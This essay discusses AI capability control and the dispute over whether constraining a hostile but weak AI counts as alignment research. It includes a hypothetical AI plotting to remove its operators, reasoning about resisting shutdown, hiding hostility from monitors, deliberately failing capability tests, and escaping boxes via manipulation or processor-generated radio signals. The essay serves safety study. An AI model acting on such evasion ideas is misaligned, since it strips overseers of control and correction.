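# Keeping a misaligned AI too weak to succeed: does limiting capability count as alignment research?

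## Two ways to be safe from a hostile AI: change its goals or limit its abilities

Part of AI safety research deals with misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with those of the people who build or use them. Developers who suspect they have such a system can try to change its goals, or they can leave the goals alone and make sure the system lacks the ability to act on them.

Suppose an AI can design alloys and coatings that no human chemist would have found. It also has the goal of getting rid of its operators, who interrupt its work and could switch it off. But it cannot form a plan that would remove them, because it has almost no knowledge of people, computer networks or locks, and it cannot keep track of a plan longer than a few steps.

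The operators are safe because any plot the system could attempt would fail, but several things could change that. A new round of training could teach the system to plan ahead. A more capable AI, or a person with a grudge, could supply a plan the system couldn't devise itself. The system's own speciality might even be enough. For example, a system that understands metal fatigue could design a part that passes inspection and cracks a year later. So besides knowing how capable the system is in general, the operators need to know that none of its abilities, alone or with outside help, would let a plot succeed.

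### Goals, capabilities and why developers cannot look up a goal

A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards by picking different actions in different circumstances. Calling something a goal doesn't imply that the system feels anything. A capability is something the system can do if it tries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI's goals and capabilities can vary separately. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) summarises his "orthogonality thesis" as the claim that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Bostrom was arguing against the assumption that more intelligent systems would naturally acquire kinder goals. His thesis also allows for the materials designer, which combines a hostile goal with narrow abilities.

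An AI can become hostile while pursuing a task that looks harmless. In Bostrom's best-known example, which Burden et al. retell, a vastly intelligent system is told to make as many paperclips as possible. Human overseers might interfere and lower the count, so the system has a reason to stop them. The same holds for many other goals, since staying in operation and gathering resources help with nearly all of them. A system built to produce as many record-breaking alloys as possible, for example, would have a reason to resist being switched off. The argument assumes that the system pursues its goal single-mindedly. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and that advanced AI might not either.

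Developers create a modern AI by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function. They adjust its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals in line by line. None of those numbers is labeled as a goal, so developers cannot simply look up each model's goals and discard the hostile models.

Good scores do not show which goals a system has, because different goals can produce the same outputs. A system will design good alloys if that is its goal, but also if it wants to win its operators' trust until it gets a chance to remove them. In a summary of Bostrom's argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares the developer to a house buyer who hires an agent. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained. Economists call this a principal-agent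 problem.

Developers can also look inside the network, though researchers have only partial methods for doing so. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cautions that people who monitor an AI for dangerous "thoughts" may have no clear idea which signs to look for or how to find them, and that the task is harder if the AI is trying to stay hidden. A very weak system might show its hostility openly because concealment takes skill, but a system that can tell when people are watching has a reason to hide it.

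### Bostrom's division

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In the ninth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides the methods for controlling one into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Later writers still use this distinction. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) quotes Bostrom's short summaries of the methods, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) condenses them further.

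| Class | Method | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a channel they have approved |
| | Incentives | Place the AI in an environment where cooperation pays, for example through rewards that humans hold |
| | Stunting | Limit the AI's cognitive abilities, for example with inferior hardware or inferior data |
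| | Tripwires | Test the AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down on signs of danger |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write explicit goals or rules into the AI |
| | Domesticity | Give the AI goals that keep its ambitions and activities small |
| | Indirect normativity | Give the AI a procedure for working out which rules or values to follow |
| | Augmentation | Start with a mind whose motives are already human or benevolent, and make it more intelligent |

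Incentives are hard to classify purely as capability control. Danaher remarks that the method seems to overlap with motivation selection, and one of Bostrom's examples shows why. The AI's final goal is to collect cryptographic tokens, strings of numbers that its developers create beforehand, lock away and destroy if it ever tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have (utility measures how far it gets what it wants), the second gives 99% of what then remains, and so on. Suppose that disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and obedience a risk below 1%. All the tokens after the next one together provide only 1% of what the AI still has to gain. The extra risk of a long-range plot therefore reduces the AI's expected utility by about as much as all those later tokens could add, and obedience would probably bring most of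 them anyway, so the AI obeys.

This reasoning holds only for an AI that wants tokens and trusts humans to keep delivering them, and Bostrom doubted that an AI would trust humans to do so. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an advanced AI is safe, similarly finds that many incentive arguments rest on assumptions about the AI's motives that are hard to justify.

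The strategy of keeping a misaligned AI too weak to succeed developed from stunting, the only one of the four methods that makes the AI itself less able. Similar methods today include data filtering, in which developers leave specific material out of a model's training data, and unlearning, in which they change a trained model to remove specific knowledge or skills.

Bostrom thought that stunting an AI posed a dilemma, because too much stunting would leave it just another piece of dumb software and too little would leave it able to overcome its handicap. He also considered "data deprivation". Danaher's example is an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry, much like the materials designer. Bostrom thought this unreliable because even a narrow body of data may contain circumstantial or implied facts that an acute mind could work out, and may bear on other fields in ways its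 compilers never noticed. A sufficiently intelligent system might also deduce a good deal from hardly any data.

These objections are strongest when applied to superintelligence, the case Bostrom was writing about. Only an extraordinary mind could reconstruct human psychology from a chemistry database, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model can work out what its developers withheld. The dilemma also assumes that an AI's abilities all rise and fall together. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on the book, asks whether an AI with many capabilities at different levels would be easier or harder to stunt by the right amount. Developers could limit an AI's dangerous abilities and still keep it useful if planning and persuasion can stay poor while chemistry becomes superb, but nobody could build the materials designer as described if these abilities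 are tied together.

### Constraint, containment and monitoring

The term "capability control" is still used loosely, so narrower terms help. For example, the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) has a section under that name whose two main solutions, confinement and switch-off mechanisms, don't make the AI any less capable.

Under a *capability constraint*, the developers of the materials designer weaken the system itself, either in general or in particular areas. For example, they might leave computer security and human psychology out of its training data. Under *containment*, they limit its surroundings, meaning its network access, tools and permissions. The system may be a brilliant strategist, but it runs on a disconnected machine and can output only recipes for alloys. Under *monitoring*, the system may be both capable and connected, but people or software watch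 it and shut it down when they see signs of a plot.

Suppose somebody copies the system onto an ordinary computer, connects it to the internet and leaves it unmonitored. The contained system can now carry out its plan, and so can the monitored one, because nobody is there to stop it. The constrained system still has no plan that works, at least at first. But the internet holds the material that its training left out, and a system that can learn from what it reads may soon learn what was withheld. Danaher notes that limiting an AI's data overlaps with restricting the information that reaches it. Withholding a subject during training is constraint, because it makes the system less able, while blocking access to that subject during use is containment, because it limits the system's surroundings.

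Both approaches can fail, but in different ways. A boxed AI needs a channel to the outside to be useful, and it could manipulate the people who communicate with it through that channel. Bostrom was sceptical even of an AI that could reply only "yes" or "no" through a teletype. There may also be channels that nobody thought of. For example, an AI might generate radio signals by moving electrons around in its own processor, so a physical box might need a cage that blocks them. *Thinking inside the box*, which examines AI systems that act only by answering questions, concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

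Alfonseca and colleagues go further and argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. Their proof supposes that a procedure could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. For any program, one can build a second program that runs the first and, if the first finishes, does something harmful. The second program causes harm exactly when the first one finishes, so the procedure could also tell which programs finish. But Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no general method can do that.

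The proof is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. It shows that no checker can be right about every possible program. The developers of one system need to judge only that system, and they can refuse to run it whenever they are in doubt. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, but they reply that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. That reply depends on how much people want the machine to do, so it leaves more hope for systems of limited ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly suggests that boxing may be infeasible for a highly intelligent AI but still useful for a more limited one.

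Monitoring depends on recognising the danger in time. Danaher describes tripwires for behaviour (such as an attempt to send a radio signal), content (such as a change in how the AI represents its final values) and ability (such as unexpectedly fast improvement at some skill). Operators who rely on a capability constraint also need ability tripwires, because they have to keep checking that the system is still weak. A hostile system that understood the tests would have a reason to do badly on them. Bostrom also expected that developers might grow impatient and start to undermine the tripwires if their project kept hitting them.

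Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes a deliberately weak inner enclosure. An AI whose abilities were approaching the dangerous level could break out of it, which would quickly lead to shutdown. The paper describes the proposal as a mix of capability control and motivational control.

### Three separate questions

Keeping a hostile AI weak works only if an AI can be harmless and still capable enough to be worth having, and if developers can hold a system at that level and know that they have.

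Limiting an AI's abilities could work and still be a poor use of scarce researchers and time. *Superintelligence 13* observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer could overtake the limited AI with an unlimited one. On that view, these methods are like a slowdown in AI research, which helps while people look for something better. The post adds that this may be too pessimistic, since an AI under such control might be almost as useful as a friendly one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

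The disagreement over whether limiting an AI's abilities counts as alignment research is partly about the word "alignment", which has a broad and a narrow sense. An exchange in 2024 centered on a hostile but weak AI of this kind. Burden et al. call an AI aligned if it "behaves according to the values of a particular entity", such as a person or an institution. A hostile AI that designs good alloys and never manages to hurt anyone comes close to meeting that definition. If "aligned" means that the AI is trying to do what its operators want, the same system is not aligned, however harmless it is. Someone could therefore believe that limiting abilities works and deserves more funding, but still not want to call it alignment research.

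## The 2024 exchange: is a hostile but weak AI a subject for alignment research?

In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano Head of AI Safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on aligning future AI systems with human interests. He had also launched a project to test what advanced models can do, which is now part of a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). His new job was to design and run such tests for the government, focusing on abilities relevant to national security.

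On 16 April 2024, Burget posted *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI Safety* to LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use. The comments turned into an argument about what counts as alignment research.

### From a job at NIST to the meaning of a word

One commenter welcomed Christiano's appointment to NIST but doubted that it was a good home for alignment research. NIST mostly writes standards for matters of settled science, and the commenter saw alignment as a young field without agreed foundations. A second commenter replied that nothing suggested Christiano would do alignment research there. The first expected the job to involve open-ended research much like METR's and counted that as alignment research, using the term more or less interchangeably with "AI safety research". The second objected to using "alignment research" for work that investigates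 whether models can do particular things.

The label made little difference to the question about NIST. The first commenter was willing to say "AI safety research" instead, but pointed out that the research would be just as unsettled under that name. The challenger conceded that every term had its problems. Another reader still wanted to know where to draw the line, and asked Buck Shlegeris what he called the work of ARC and METR. Shlegeris is the chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops and tests countermeasures against AI systems that may be working against their users.

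The answer gave the narrow definition, that alignment research is "research into making models be aligned". An aligned model is, for example, one that doesn't perform much worse than it can and isn't purposefully trying to kill people. On this definition ARC does alignment research, but METR and Redwood do not. METR tests a model's abilities but doesn't change the model, and Redwood's countermeasures are meant to work even if the model stays hostile. People at Redwood have not always used the term so strictly. Shlegeris describes Redwood on a forum profile as a nonprofit "focused on applied alignment research".

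A deliberately weakened AI can still meet the condition about performance. A model violates that condition when it holds back and performs worse than it is able to, for instance by failing a test that it could have passed. Developers who leave computer security out of a model's training lower its ability, which doesn't make it perform below that ability. The hostile materials designer could meet the condition by designing alloys as well as it can.

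The AI's hostility should disqualify it from counting as aligned, although the wording leaves some doubt, because an AI that wants its operators gone but sees no way to get rid of them may not be trying anything at the moment. The narrow side presumably meant to exclude such a system, and a later comment in the thread explicitly excluded it by tying alignment to what an AI wants for its own sake.

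Rob Bensinger defines "alignment research" much more broadly, as AI research whose purpose is "making it possible to safely do ambitious things with sufficiently-capable AI". Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, but was giving his own view. The definition appears in *All of Rob Bensinger's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong page that collects his contributions.

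The words "ambitious" and "sufficiently-capable" in Bensinger's definition rule out not building AI, or building a system too weak to do anything of interest, even though either would keep people safe from AI. He also included Chris Olah's interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. The immediate benefit of this work is a better understanding of a model, which may help people predict and control later ones, but it doesn't make the model itself any less inclined to kill people.

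Bensinger doesn't say in his comment whether METR's tests qualify, but his reason for including interpretability applies to them fairly well, because tests of what a model can do also help people predict it. These tests matter even more to developers who rely on a model's weakness. Someone who accepts the broad definition therefore has a reason to agree with the first commenter about METR, even though METR doesn't change the models it tests.

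### Air gaps, nanotechnology and a killer too dumb to succeed

Bensinger illustrated his definition with three cases. In one, researchers work out how to "airgap" an AI, meaning to keep it on machines with no connection to any outside network. He would not necessarily call that alignment research, because it has more to do with designing the AI's environment than with designing the AI, shaping its mind, or predicting and controlling it.

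In another scenario, researchers make an AI too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators, but keep it superhumanly good at nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Bensinger considered this a central example of alignment research. He acknowledged that the method limits a capability and doesn't give the AI any particular goal, but the work still changes the AI itself, and success would let people use it for something ambitious.

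The dispute centers on the remaining case, in which researchers know that an AI is trying to kill them and constrain its capabilities so that it still wants to but is too dumb to find a way. Bensinger expected this to force the AI to work with people, assuming that cooperation would then get it more of what it wants. He called the work "a pretty central example of alignment research", though not a kind he felt optimistic about. He thought researchers don't have to address whether the AI is trying to kill them, and that they should also consider other approaches and judge all of them by their results.

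The nanotechnology AI and the would-be killer are both examples of capability constraints, but they require different things of their developers. Bensinger didn't specify what the nanotechnology AI wants. If its goals don't conflict with its operators' goals, it has no reason to search for ways to deceive them, and a gap in the developers' precautions could go unnoticed for years. The would-be killer is looking for such a gap, so its developers have to make sure that every plan it can come up with will fail, including plans they haven't thought of.

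The nanotechnology AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think of deceiving people, and someone who wanted to sabotage the project could simply suggest it. Whether that would be enough depends on why the AI is inept at deception. A system that has never thought of lying might lie well once someone proposes it, but one that cannot model what other people believe would probably still lie badly.

Bensinger's later comment on a plan to use many limited AI systems, only slightly better than humans, as alignment researchers helps explain his lack of optimism. He thought that the range in which a system is "dumb enough to be safe" but still smart enough to be very helpful for alignment was narrow, or didn't exist at all with the methods people were likely to have. He also doubted that anyone could verify such a system's honesty or check its solutions well enough. He could doubt that the strategy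 would work and still class it as alignment research. He had earlier called the work both central and unpromising in the same sentence.

### Where an AI's mind ends and its surroundings begin

Bensinger's treatment of the air gap implies a distinction between designing an AI's mind and designing its surroundings, which roughly matches the distinction between capability constraint and containment. It is easy to draw for a neural network on a disconnected computer, because disconnecting the computer doesn't change the neural network.

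But many AI systems combine a network with ordinary software that gives it documents, tools and the results of its earlier work. Suppose the materials designer's network can keep track of only a few steps of a plan. The software keeps a notebook file that the network reads before each step and updates afterwards, so the system can follow a plan for months. When the developers notice this and remove the notebook, the system can no longer organise a plot.

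If "the AI" means only the network, removing the notebook takes away a tool. This resembles cutting a cable, so on Bensinger's account it isn't clearly alignment research. If "the AI" means the network and its software together, removing the notebook takes away the AI's long-term memory, which makes it a central example of alignment research. Asking what a stolen copy could do doesn't settle the question, because a thief who copied only the network could attach a new notebook, while one who copied the whole system would have an AI that still couldn't plan.

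The operators are equally safe whether the limit is described as part of the system's mind or part of its surroundings. They need to know how easily someone could give the ability back, and that distinction is only a rough guide. A notebook is trivial to restore, but knowledge that a network never acquired may take a good deal of training to add, unless the system can learn from what it reads.

Bensinger's wording allows for unclear cases. He said he wouldn't "necessarily" count the air gap, and he described it as less about the AI and more about its environment, so the difference is one of degree. His list of what belongs to work on the AI is harder to reconcile with this distinction, because it includes "controlling it", and an air gap is one way to control an AI. Redwood's countermeasures could also be hard to classify. If developers train a second AI to watch the first, the watcher is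 part of the first AI's environment, but somebody still has to shape the watcher's mind.

Bensinger's exclusion of the air gap is also in some tension with his advice that researchers focus on results. An air gap that stops a hostile AI from doing harm seems to have as good a claim to be alignment research as a missing social skill that does the same. Bensinger can answer this only by relying on the opening words of his definition, which covers *AI research* with a certain purpose. Work that belongs to network security can then fall outside the definition however much it helps. His definition is therefore less purely about outcomes than his advice suggests, because work has to be about AI as well as serve the right purpose.

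### The objection: alignment means good intentions

One objector replied that it was "pretty sad" to describe all of these end states as alignment. The objector considered "alignment" an extremely natural word for an AI that "actually terminally has good intentions", meaning that it wants good things for their own sake. An AI that behaves well only because bad behaviour would fail doesn't qualify. The objector granted that work on weak or socially inept AI might help people to make AI more aligned eventually. But many other things would help too, such as earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary), and people don't call a banker who funds alignment research an alignment researcher.

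The objector was willing to accept the broad sense if the field had already settled on it. The field would then need a new term for research that aims directly at good intentions, and the objector half-jokingly proposed "actually real-alignment-targeting-directly alignment research".

The same complaint came up in a separate exchange, Bensinger's, about how to get an AI with no hostile goals to manufacture diamonds. Instead of giving it a lofty goal, developers could give it small, bounded jobs such as planning the layout of a factory, ordering the equipment or supervising a day's construction. One participant thought this approach reasonable but noted that nobody was trying to instil any values in the system, and wanted to call it "usable and robust tool construction" rather than AI alignment. So some people on the narrow side object to calling even useful, harmless systems aligned, as well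 as would-be murderers, if their developers never tried to give them good intentions.

The comparison with earning to give is easier to answer than the claim about what the word naturally means. Bensinger's definition already excludes the banker, because banking isn't AI research. But it would include training an AI to be better at mathematics in the hope that it will one day help with safety, which few people would call alignment research. The broad definition needs to require that the work contribute fairly directly to safety.

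Constraining a hostile AI would meet that requirement, because the constraint, if it works, is what keeps people safe. Only someone who already takes alignment to mean good intentions would see the constraint as a mere aid to alignment. The earning-to-give argument therefore adds little to the claim about what "alignment" means.

### How far the replies answer it

Bensinger first pointed out that English has clearer words for good intentions, such as "well-intentioned", "nice" and "benevolent". Researchers also had "value loading" and "value learning" for the project of getting good intentions into an AI, so the narrow side could give up the word "alignment" and still say what it means. But the broad side could use "AI safety", as the first commenter had been willing to do. Bensinger would lose some precision by switching, because "AI safety" also covers air gaps and much else that he didn't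 have in mind. Still, the fact that the narrow side has other words doesn't show which side should keep "alignment".

He then appealed to ordinary usage. To him, "aligned person" suggests someone who will behave in the right ways more than someone who wishes him the best. When he hears that Russia and China are aligned, he assumes that their intentions play a big role, but that their circumstances and capabilities matter too. Such alignment can be temporary, and it rarely means that either country values the other's interests as highly as its own.

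The comparison with states answers part of the objection. If two governments can be aligned while each looks after its own interests, then alignment doesn't require good intentions held for their own sake. But the comparison doesn't support Bensinger on the hostile but weak AI. If one state wants to destroy another but lacks the army to do it, people say the stronger state has deterred or contained the weaker one, not that the two are aligned.

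The objector made much the same point by imagining a developer who, using the word broadly, announced that an AI was "aligned" because it wouldn't get away with murdering everyone, even though it might desperately crave to. Bensinger replied that this sounded like a lot of political alliances. He added that calling two political actors "aligned" is arguably an even weaker claim than calling them "allies", but admitted that all these analogies are flawed because AI is different.

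Some alliances do fit his description. Britain and the Soviet Union fought on the same side from 1941 with little goodwill between their governments. But they had a common enemy, so for a time they shared an aim. A weak and hostile AI that works for its operators because a revolt would fail may share no aim with them. The comparison is closer if the AI has settled into steady cooperation, as Bensinger hoped it would, than if it keeps plotting and failing.

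His other example came from engineering, where parts can be aligned just by being in the right place relative to each other. This shows that the word has uses unconnected with intentions, but not that it suits something with bad intentions. The objector could also take an example from engineering. If a car pulls to the left and the driver holds it straight by gripping the wheel, the car goes where it should, but a mechanic will still say that the wheels are out of alignment.

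Bensinger also denied that "alignment" had obviously been about intentions originally. He said that usage had been spread by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and by Christiano, whose appointment had started the thread.

His argument about results matters more in practice. He thought researchers should focus on the outcomes they want and how to reach them, more than on a crisp technical concept that would be at best a loose proxy for those outcomes. He considered this more urgent as superintelligence seemed to get closer. He wrote that if the field had no word for AI that in fact leads to good results, it would be very important to invent one.

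This is a good reason to have such a concept and to fund more than one way of reaching good outcomes, but a weaker reason to call the concept "alignment", since researchers who say "AI safety" can care about results just as much. The broad usage can also hide whether a model is safe because it has good intentions or because it is too weak to do harm, which anyone deciding whether to build a stronger version has to know. If a developer reports that a model is aligned when it is merely too weak to do harm, the next round of training may make the report false. A model with good intentions might also lose them in training, but an increase in its abilities would not by itself make it dangerous in the same way.

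Another commenter proposed three overlapping terms for the field: "AI safety" for measurement and control, "AI alignment" for getting an AI to do what its operators want, and "AI value-alignment" for getting it to understand and care about what people need. They put Redwood and METR mainly under safety, and ARC partly under safety and partly under alignment. The hostile but weak AI would presumably fall under safety. The scheme gives every kind of work a name, but it uses the narrow meaning of "alignment", which was the point in dispute.

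Bensinger could have made a better defence than any of his analogies by pointing out that he had defined alignment *research*, and that people can research a problem without removing its cause. Insulin keeps many people with diabetes alive without curing them, and work on insulin is still a central part of diabetes research. In the same way, keeping a hostile AI too weak to succeed could be alignment research even if the AI never becomes aligned. This defence would have let Bensinger accept the objector's point about the murderous AI and keep his definition.

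The objector could answer that diabetes research is named after the disease, while "alignment" names the desired state, and that work on insulin would not count as "cure research". That reply is fair if "alignment research" means research that produces aligned AI, as in the narrow definition. It is weaker if the term means research on the alignment problem, understood as how to get ambitious work out of powerful AI without disaster. People use the term both ways, so ordinary usage doesn't settle which meaning is correct.

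By the time of the thread, Bensinger had mostly given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" in one sense. He recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" where the difference matters. An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and outcome alignment if running it leads to good results, whatever the reason. A hostile AI lacks intent alignment however weak it is. Weakness alone doesn't give it outcome alignment either, because an AI that fails to kill anyone but refuses to do any useful work produces no good results.

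## How "AI alignment" acquired a broad and a narrow meaning

Bensinger recommended the terms "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment" after AI researchers had been using "alignment" for both ideas for about ten years.

MIRI earlier called the subject "Friendly AI", a term introduced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. By 2009 the term had appeared in a leading university textbook on AI by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. But Bensinger thought the name was misleading. MIRI meant it to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct, while "friendly" suggested that the only task was to give a machine good values. MIRI wanted a more neutral word, and by Bensinger's account it worked with Russell to introduce "alignment".

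### Three people define the word

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that the danger from AI lies in very good decisions made for the wrong objective. If an AI runs a factory with a hundred variables and its objective depends on only ten, it will often push the other ninety to extreme values, and one of those might be the amount of poison in a river. Russell wanted the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and instead build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem, and he thought people would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate around humans.

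A MIRI paper from about the same time called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition is also about goals, although "reliably" suggests that the system has to be good at pursuing them.

The broad definition comes from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky (2015) used the term in *AI alignment* for the whole research topic of developing advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He even included the debate over how fast an AI's abilities might grow. Russell's value alignment problem became one part of this larger field.

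Yudkowsky also explained why he preferred "alignment" to the alternatives. He compared an advanced AI to a rocket that has to point in the right direction. "Control problem" sounded to him as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He thought "AI safety" sounded like a separate job. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", and he thought people who build an advanced AI should likewise treat pointing it in the right direction as part of building it.

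Research on a hostile but weak AI could fall under his definition, because running such an AI could produce good outcomes. His rocket analogy suggests a different conclusion. The AI resembles a rocket that is aimed at a city but doesn't have enough fuel to reach it, so its builders have made it less dangerous without improving its aim.

Christiano adopted the term "alignment" later. He had been using "AI control" to mean getting an AI to try to do what people want. (Researchers now use "AI control" to mean keeping AI use safe even if the AI works against its safeguards.) In a 2017 email discussion, Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "alignment" for the problem Bostrom had described, in which humans are the principal and the AI they build is their agent. Christiano reasoned that this problem is solved if the agent is trying to do what the principal wants. He later thought he had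 probably misunderstood Bensinger.

In *AI alignment topics*, a description of research he hoped to fund, Christiano had also defined alignment more broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests".

On 7 April 2018 he published the narrow definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect or even build an unaligned AI by mistake. More knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. By the same reasoning, making a hostile AI weaker does not make it more aligned.

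Christiano also distinguished alignment from what Bostrom called the control problem, which is how to cope with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator. Alignment is one approach to that problem. It aims to prevent the difference in preferences, so it excludes techniques such as putting the AI in a very secure box. Keeping a hostile AI too weak to succeed would therefore be work on the control problem but not on alignment.

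Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked this definition because it separates an AI's motivation from its competence. A system that tries to do what people want can still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction, so he saw motivation as the urgent part. On this view, the remaining task is to make a well-motivated AI competent enough to succeed. Deliberately making an AI less competent neither improves its motivation nor helps it succeed, which may be partly why such work has no obvious place in this scheme.

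### "Intent alignment" and "outcome alignment"

In the discussion of Christiano's definition, Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, worried that readers would confuse it with MIRI's. Someone who wrote that alignment was going well might mean only that AIs were trying to help, but a reader might conclude that AIs would soon produce good outcomes. Dai later recalled that Christiano switched to "intent alignment" after that discussion. Christiano used that term in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, but in *AI alignment*, on his website, he still uses the shorter term for building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do".

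Participants in one forum discussion treated the difference between intent alignment and outcome alignment as separate from the difference between what a person asks an AI to do and that person's true goals. An AI could intend to carry out the request, succeed in carrying it out, intend to serve the true goals, or succeed in serving them. A hostile but weak AI has neither of the good intentions, but it might still do what it was asked, and even serve its operators' true goals, if helping is its best option.

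The commenter who contrasted the two terms objected that "outcome alignment" doesn't separate alignment research from capabilities research, because making an AI more capable can also improve its effects. The commenter proposed comparing outcomes that are equally hard for an AI to bring about, and counting work as alignment if it makes those outcomes more desirable.

A selective constraint does fairly well on this test. If developers remove an AI's skill at deception but leave its skill at nanotechnology, they rule out some bad outcomes and keep good ones that are just as hard to achieve. A general constraint does worse because it rules out difficult outcomes, both good and bad, and doesn't necessarily improve those that remain.

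### Who used the word first

Christiano and Dai disagreed about the history as well as the definition. Dai, relying mainly on the Arbital page, said that "AI alignment" clearly had a broader meaning than Christiano's when it was first used. Christiano at first believed that Yudkowsky had written the page after Christiano switched to the term "alignment", partly because the Internet Archive had no copy from before late 2017. He then accepted that the page was older and showed an earlier, very broad usage.

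It is still uncertain when the broad definition was written. Yudkowsky created the page on 26 March 2015 and updated it on 27 January 2017. Dai had a screenshot of the broad definition from January 2017 but couldn't find the original version. The definition is therefore at least a year older than Christiano's 2018 post, but it may not go back to 2015.

Christiano, in turn, pointed out that Russell's essay and the early MIRI paper both tied alignment to an AI's goals or values, and that nearly every problem people discussed under the name was about pointing an AI in the right direction. In his view, some people had used the word broadly, but it had no agreed broad meaning. In a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he also said that alignment never meant simply preventing AI from killing everyone.

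Bensinger blamed a failure of coordination between MIRI and Russell, who introduced the word together but had different ideas of what it should mean. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* traces almost every current use of the term at least partly back to MIRI. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle the argument, because people at MIRI used the word in both the broad and the narrow sense.

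The history partly supports both meanings. The earliest known uses concern goals, and under Russell's, as under Christiano's, a hostile but weak AI would not count as aligned. But these early uses refer to human values or beneficial goals, which are not the same as whatever an operator wants. And when Yudkowsky defined alignment as the name of a research field, he defined it broadly. Someone who thinks the oldest meaning should be used would first have to choose between the oldest use of "aligned" and the oldest definition of the field.

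### The case for the narrow sense

Christiano called Yudkowsky's definition "absolutely terrible". He objected that deciding what counts as alignment would require settling a complicated question about facts and values, and that practically anything might count. Most people who work on AI believe that their work helps it produce good outcomes. The definition would include all of AI ethics, if that research helps, and any increase in capabilities that makes good outcomes more likely. One of his examples was making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war.

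He also thought that people who used such a broad definition had little right to complain when AI companies used "alignment" for whatever they liked. This criticism works well against Yudkowsky's wording but less well against Bensinger's later definition, which covers only AI research with a particular purpose, although people would still disagree about which research serves that purpose.

A 2023 note on terminology made a different argument. It recommended using "AI alignment" only for intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to *try* to do what people want. The note identified two other common uses: getting AI systems to do what people want, and the whole effort to keep AI from causing human extinction, also known as AI existential safety. It rejected the first because it describes most AI research, and the second because calling existential safety "alignment" suggests that good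 intentions are the only route to safety.

This argument helps the strategy of keeping a hostile AI weak, even though it doesn't call that strategy alignment. People who equate alignment with safety, and also take alignment to mean good intentions, may never consider that an AI with bad intentions could be kept harmless. Using separate words makes it easier to see capability constraints as another route to safety. But a funder who supports only "alignment research" might then overlook them. Which effect is larger depends on how funders and researchers choose their projects, and the note contains no evidence about that.

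*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* adds that conflating "alignment" with "safety" tends to make the situation look better than it is. Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could help a small group seize power, or serve a company that cares only about profit. Developers may also call a model aligned when they only mean that it seems aligned to them, since they have no reliable way to check its goals.

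That post also describes how the word spread after GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate words if a user started a suitable list for it to continue, but it didn't reliably follow instructions. Further training turned models like it into usable products, and many researchers began to use "alignment" for getting a language model to do what people want. This usage is close to the first one in the 2023 note. It also leads people to call simple mistakes misalignment. A comment on *Don't call it AI alignment* describes an image generator that draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers because it doesn't know that people care about the number. Christiano's definition would treat that mistake as a lack of knowledge rather than as misalignment.

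The term "AI alignment" has become popular, but its meaning hasn't become clearer. *Alignment and Safety, part one* quotes its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that "AI alignment" had replaced "AI safety" as the usual term for technical work on existential risk from AI, and was more specific to that risk. The same post describes a recent conversation with a researcher who did "alignment" but "not that crazy safety stuff".

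### The case for the broad sense

One argument for the broad sense is that it came before Christiano's. Dai thought Christiano had probably created the confusion unintentionally, and that people should return to the original definition. He pointed out that the AI Alignment Forum, a research website, was named after the whole field. This argument is weaker because the history is uncertain. Even if the broad sense clearly came first, that would be a limited reason to keep a definition that confuses people.

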